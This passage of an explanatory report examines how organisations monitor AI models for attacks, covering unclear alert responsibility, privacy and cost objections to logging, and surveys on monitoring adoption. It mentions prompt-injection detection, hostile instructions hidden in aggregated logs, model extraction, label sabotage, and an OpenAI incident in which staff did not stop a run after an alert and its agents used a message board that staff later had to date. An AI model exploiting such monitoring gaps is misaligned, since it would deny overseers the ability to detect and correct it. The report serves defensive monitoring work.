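Attendees also had little visibility into models run by other companies. They could not see what outside applications did with their data, and vendors kept adding AI features to products their organisations already used. Some employees used AI services through personal accounts, and their employers might have no record of it.

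General security surveys suggest that few businesses examine their suppliers closely. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 15 per cent of all businesses and 48 per cent of large ones reviewed the cyber risks posed by their immediate suppliers. A business that has never asked its suppliers about passwords or backups is unlikely to have negotiated access to the version history of a supplier's model.

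### When nobody knows what to do with an alert

Attendees did not always know what would happen after a system detected an anomaly. They asked who was responsible for fixing a problem, who had the authority to act on it, and whether to report odd model behaviour through the same channel as an ordinary software vulnerability. At OpenAI in June 2026, staff investigated an alert but did not stop the run, so better detection would not have helped much.

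The UK survey found that 25 per cent of businesses, and 76 per cent of large ones, had a formal plan for responding to cyber incidents. These are general plans, and may not give anyone the power to switch off a model or stop its retraining.

### The privacy and cost objections

More detailed logs help investigators, but they also record what people tell a model in confidence. Attendees asked how they could review logs while preserving privacy, and one paper in the NIST review gives the example of language models in therapy apps. Removing names is not always enough because, as another paper points out, the times and details of a user's activity may identify them even if their identifier reveals nothing. Privacy law and promises to business customers can also prevent a company from sharing its logs, which makes it harder to trace an attacker who uses several providers.

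One response is to publish or review only aggregated information, such as the topics people discuss with a chatbot. This can show broad changes in use while exposing less about individuals, but it would be little help in finding a single injected email, because the hostile instruction would be recorded only under a category such as "help with correspondence". Zavrak's detector performed far worse on unfamiliar tasks without the text of tool calls, so an operator that keeps only metadata loses some ability to detect attacks.

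The privacy objection is strong, but it supports limiting access and retention better than it supports keeping no text. An operator could encrypt full records, delete most of them after a few months, keep flagged sessions longer, and require a second person's approval before an analyst opens one. Deletion can still remove records that an investigation later needs. OpenAI, for example, needed sessions from three months earlier to date the first use of its agents' message board.

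Attendees also objected to the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring". For text, storage is probably the smallest of these. A chatbot that handles a million four-kilobyte exchanges a day produces about 1.5 terabytes of logs a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Analysts' time costs far more. If a detector flags one exchange in a thousand and each flag takes five minutes to review, the operator needs more than ten full-time analysts to cover 83 hours of review a day.

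Agents are more expensive to monitor because a long task can produce hundreds of pages of tool results. One paper in the review predicts that developers may have to accept slightly less capable models or higher running costs so that they can still monitor agents' behaviour. Some detectors now need much less computing, as Anthropic found when it tested its classifiers, but using less computing does not reduce the number of false alerts that reach people.

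Several attendees thought organisations would avoid monitoring unless it became cheaper. One noted that a supplier has little reason to build it if customers will not pay for the extra feature. Organisations also struggle to hire qualified staff, and another attendee warned that a shortage of experts can lead to "blind spots and overconfidence".

### How many organisations monitor their models

Leest and colleagues came closest to finding out what model teams record. They held seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. The groups described incidents they had worked on and the information they had used. The table shows how many groups systematically captured each type of information.

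| Information about the model in use | Groups, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Summaries of predictions, such as the share of positive results | 6 |
| Summaries of inputs, such as the share of missing values | 5 |
| Summaries of actions taken, such as how often the system intervened | 4 |
| Outcomes, such as sales | 4 |
| Serving measures, such as response time | 3 |
| Version of the decision settings | 1 |

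The entries for inputs and predictions are summaries, which work well for detecting broken data feeds. A bank that kept only these summaries would see its daily share of approved payments, but could not find the run of near-identical attempts that led to one approval. The table may understate what the teams keep, because the researchers asked about faults rather than attacks and a group could record something without mentioning it. Still, only one group reported recording the version of its decision settings, which an investigator needs to spot a changed threshold.

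Four of the seven groups were at an early stage, which Leest and colleagues define as mostly manual work with basic tracking that teams rarely act on. Some teams also had trouble judging their models because the system's own actions hid the outcome. For example, if a bank blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was legitimate, which makes false positives hard to count.

Leest and colleagues also cite an industry survey in which 77 per cent of respondents had either no monitoring tools or tools they had built themselves. That group would include both a bank with an excellent home-made system and a start-up with no tools, so the figure is not a failure rate.

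The UK survey has a more representative sample. It uses random probability sampling and aims to represent businesses of all sizes, according to the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*. Between August and December 2025, interviewers found that 31 per cent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24 per cent had practices or processes to manage the cyber risks from using it.

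Together the two figures come to about 7 per cent of all UK businesses. This is a rough upper limit on the share that monitor models for attacks, because a "practice" could be just a rule about what staff may paste into a chatbot. The 24 per cent may understate the share among businesses that already use AI, since the group includes some that were only considering it. Small firms dominate the overall result, and many of them do little general monitoring either; only 30 per cent of all businesses monitored their users.

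### Surveys from 2020 and 2022

Earlier studies found many of the same problems. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed a model developer and a person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Ten were cybersecurity organisations, none were start-ups, and most operated in the United States or Europe.

Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently counting three government bodies that had not answered satisfactorily. Five of the 28 had working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst thought attacks on models looked "futuristic" and worried more about phishing and malware. Some organisations that rented models expected the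 provider to secure them.

Kumar and colleagues found that security analysts had no operational insight into machine-learning systems. The researchers recommended that developers run the attacks they most feared, check that each one left a trace in the logs, and send those records to the system where analysts already collected alerts. They also asked for a shared catalogue of attacks, which MITRE's ATLAS now provides. Their testing advice was written for systems such as image classifiers, but it is equally useful for language models.

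*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people recruited through personal contacts and online communities. Only about 50 reported having models in production for at least a year. Up to a quarter were academics without industry experience, and the sample leaned towards Europe and the United States. The question about organisations' security measures offered choices such as documentation, security testing and incident response, but not logging or monitoring, so the survey gives no adoption rate for either.

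About half of the respondents thought an attack on their AI systems in the next year was unlikely. Many had specific reasons, such as outsiders being unable to query the model or reach its training data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that concern may have been low because organisations gave outsiders little access to their models. Limited access was a reasonable defence of some teams' priorities, but it is much less convincing for a chatbot open to the public or an assistant that reads email from strangers.

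A less flattering explanation is that teams put working features first. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) attributes this finding to interviews by Boenisch and colleagues, who concluded that people who built models had low awareness of security and privacy threats. The two explanations could apply to different organisations.

Across these studies, people report too little expertise, unsuitable tools and unclear responsibility for rented models. The samples differ too much to measure progress since 2020. Kumar and colleagues deliberately interviewed security staff, Leest and colleagues mostly met data scientists and engineers, and the largest NIST workshop had many academics.

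### Attacks that respondents know about

In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 17.3 per cent of respondents had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI systems. When asked about the most serious one, only five people (3.6 per cent) described something the researchers classed as an attack on machine learning. Others described data breaches, stolen computing resources or botnets, or gave too little detail.

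Even among the five, not all were clear attacks. Two concerned driverless cars that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. One described users who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances, much like the résumé seller. Another reported that workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and sabotaged the labels. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, a respondent had seen users try different comments to find out what triggered a spam model, then share what they learned.

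These replies show that some teams notice probing and poisoning without a specialised detector. Like published incidents, the replies cannot be used to calculate an attack rate. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations with more known incidents also had more security measures. The organisations may have added measures in response to incidents, or the measures may have helped them notice incidents. The UK government similarly warns that its own survey omits attacks that businesses failed to identify.

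If two companies each face ten extraction attempts in a year, one might detect four by comparing queries across accounts, while the other keeps no inputs and detects none. In a survey, the company with better monitoring would appear to have the worse security problem. Asking whether a company has monitoring would not show how good that monitoring is either, since OpenAI could truthfully have answered yes in June 2026.

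NIST asked attendees at its two smaller workshops what they monitored, what was missing and what obstacles they faced, but not what their monitoring had detected. A survey would reveal more if it asked when the organisation last planted a test attack, whether an alert appeared, how long the alert took to reach a person, and what that person did.
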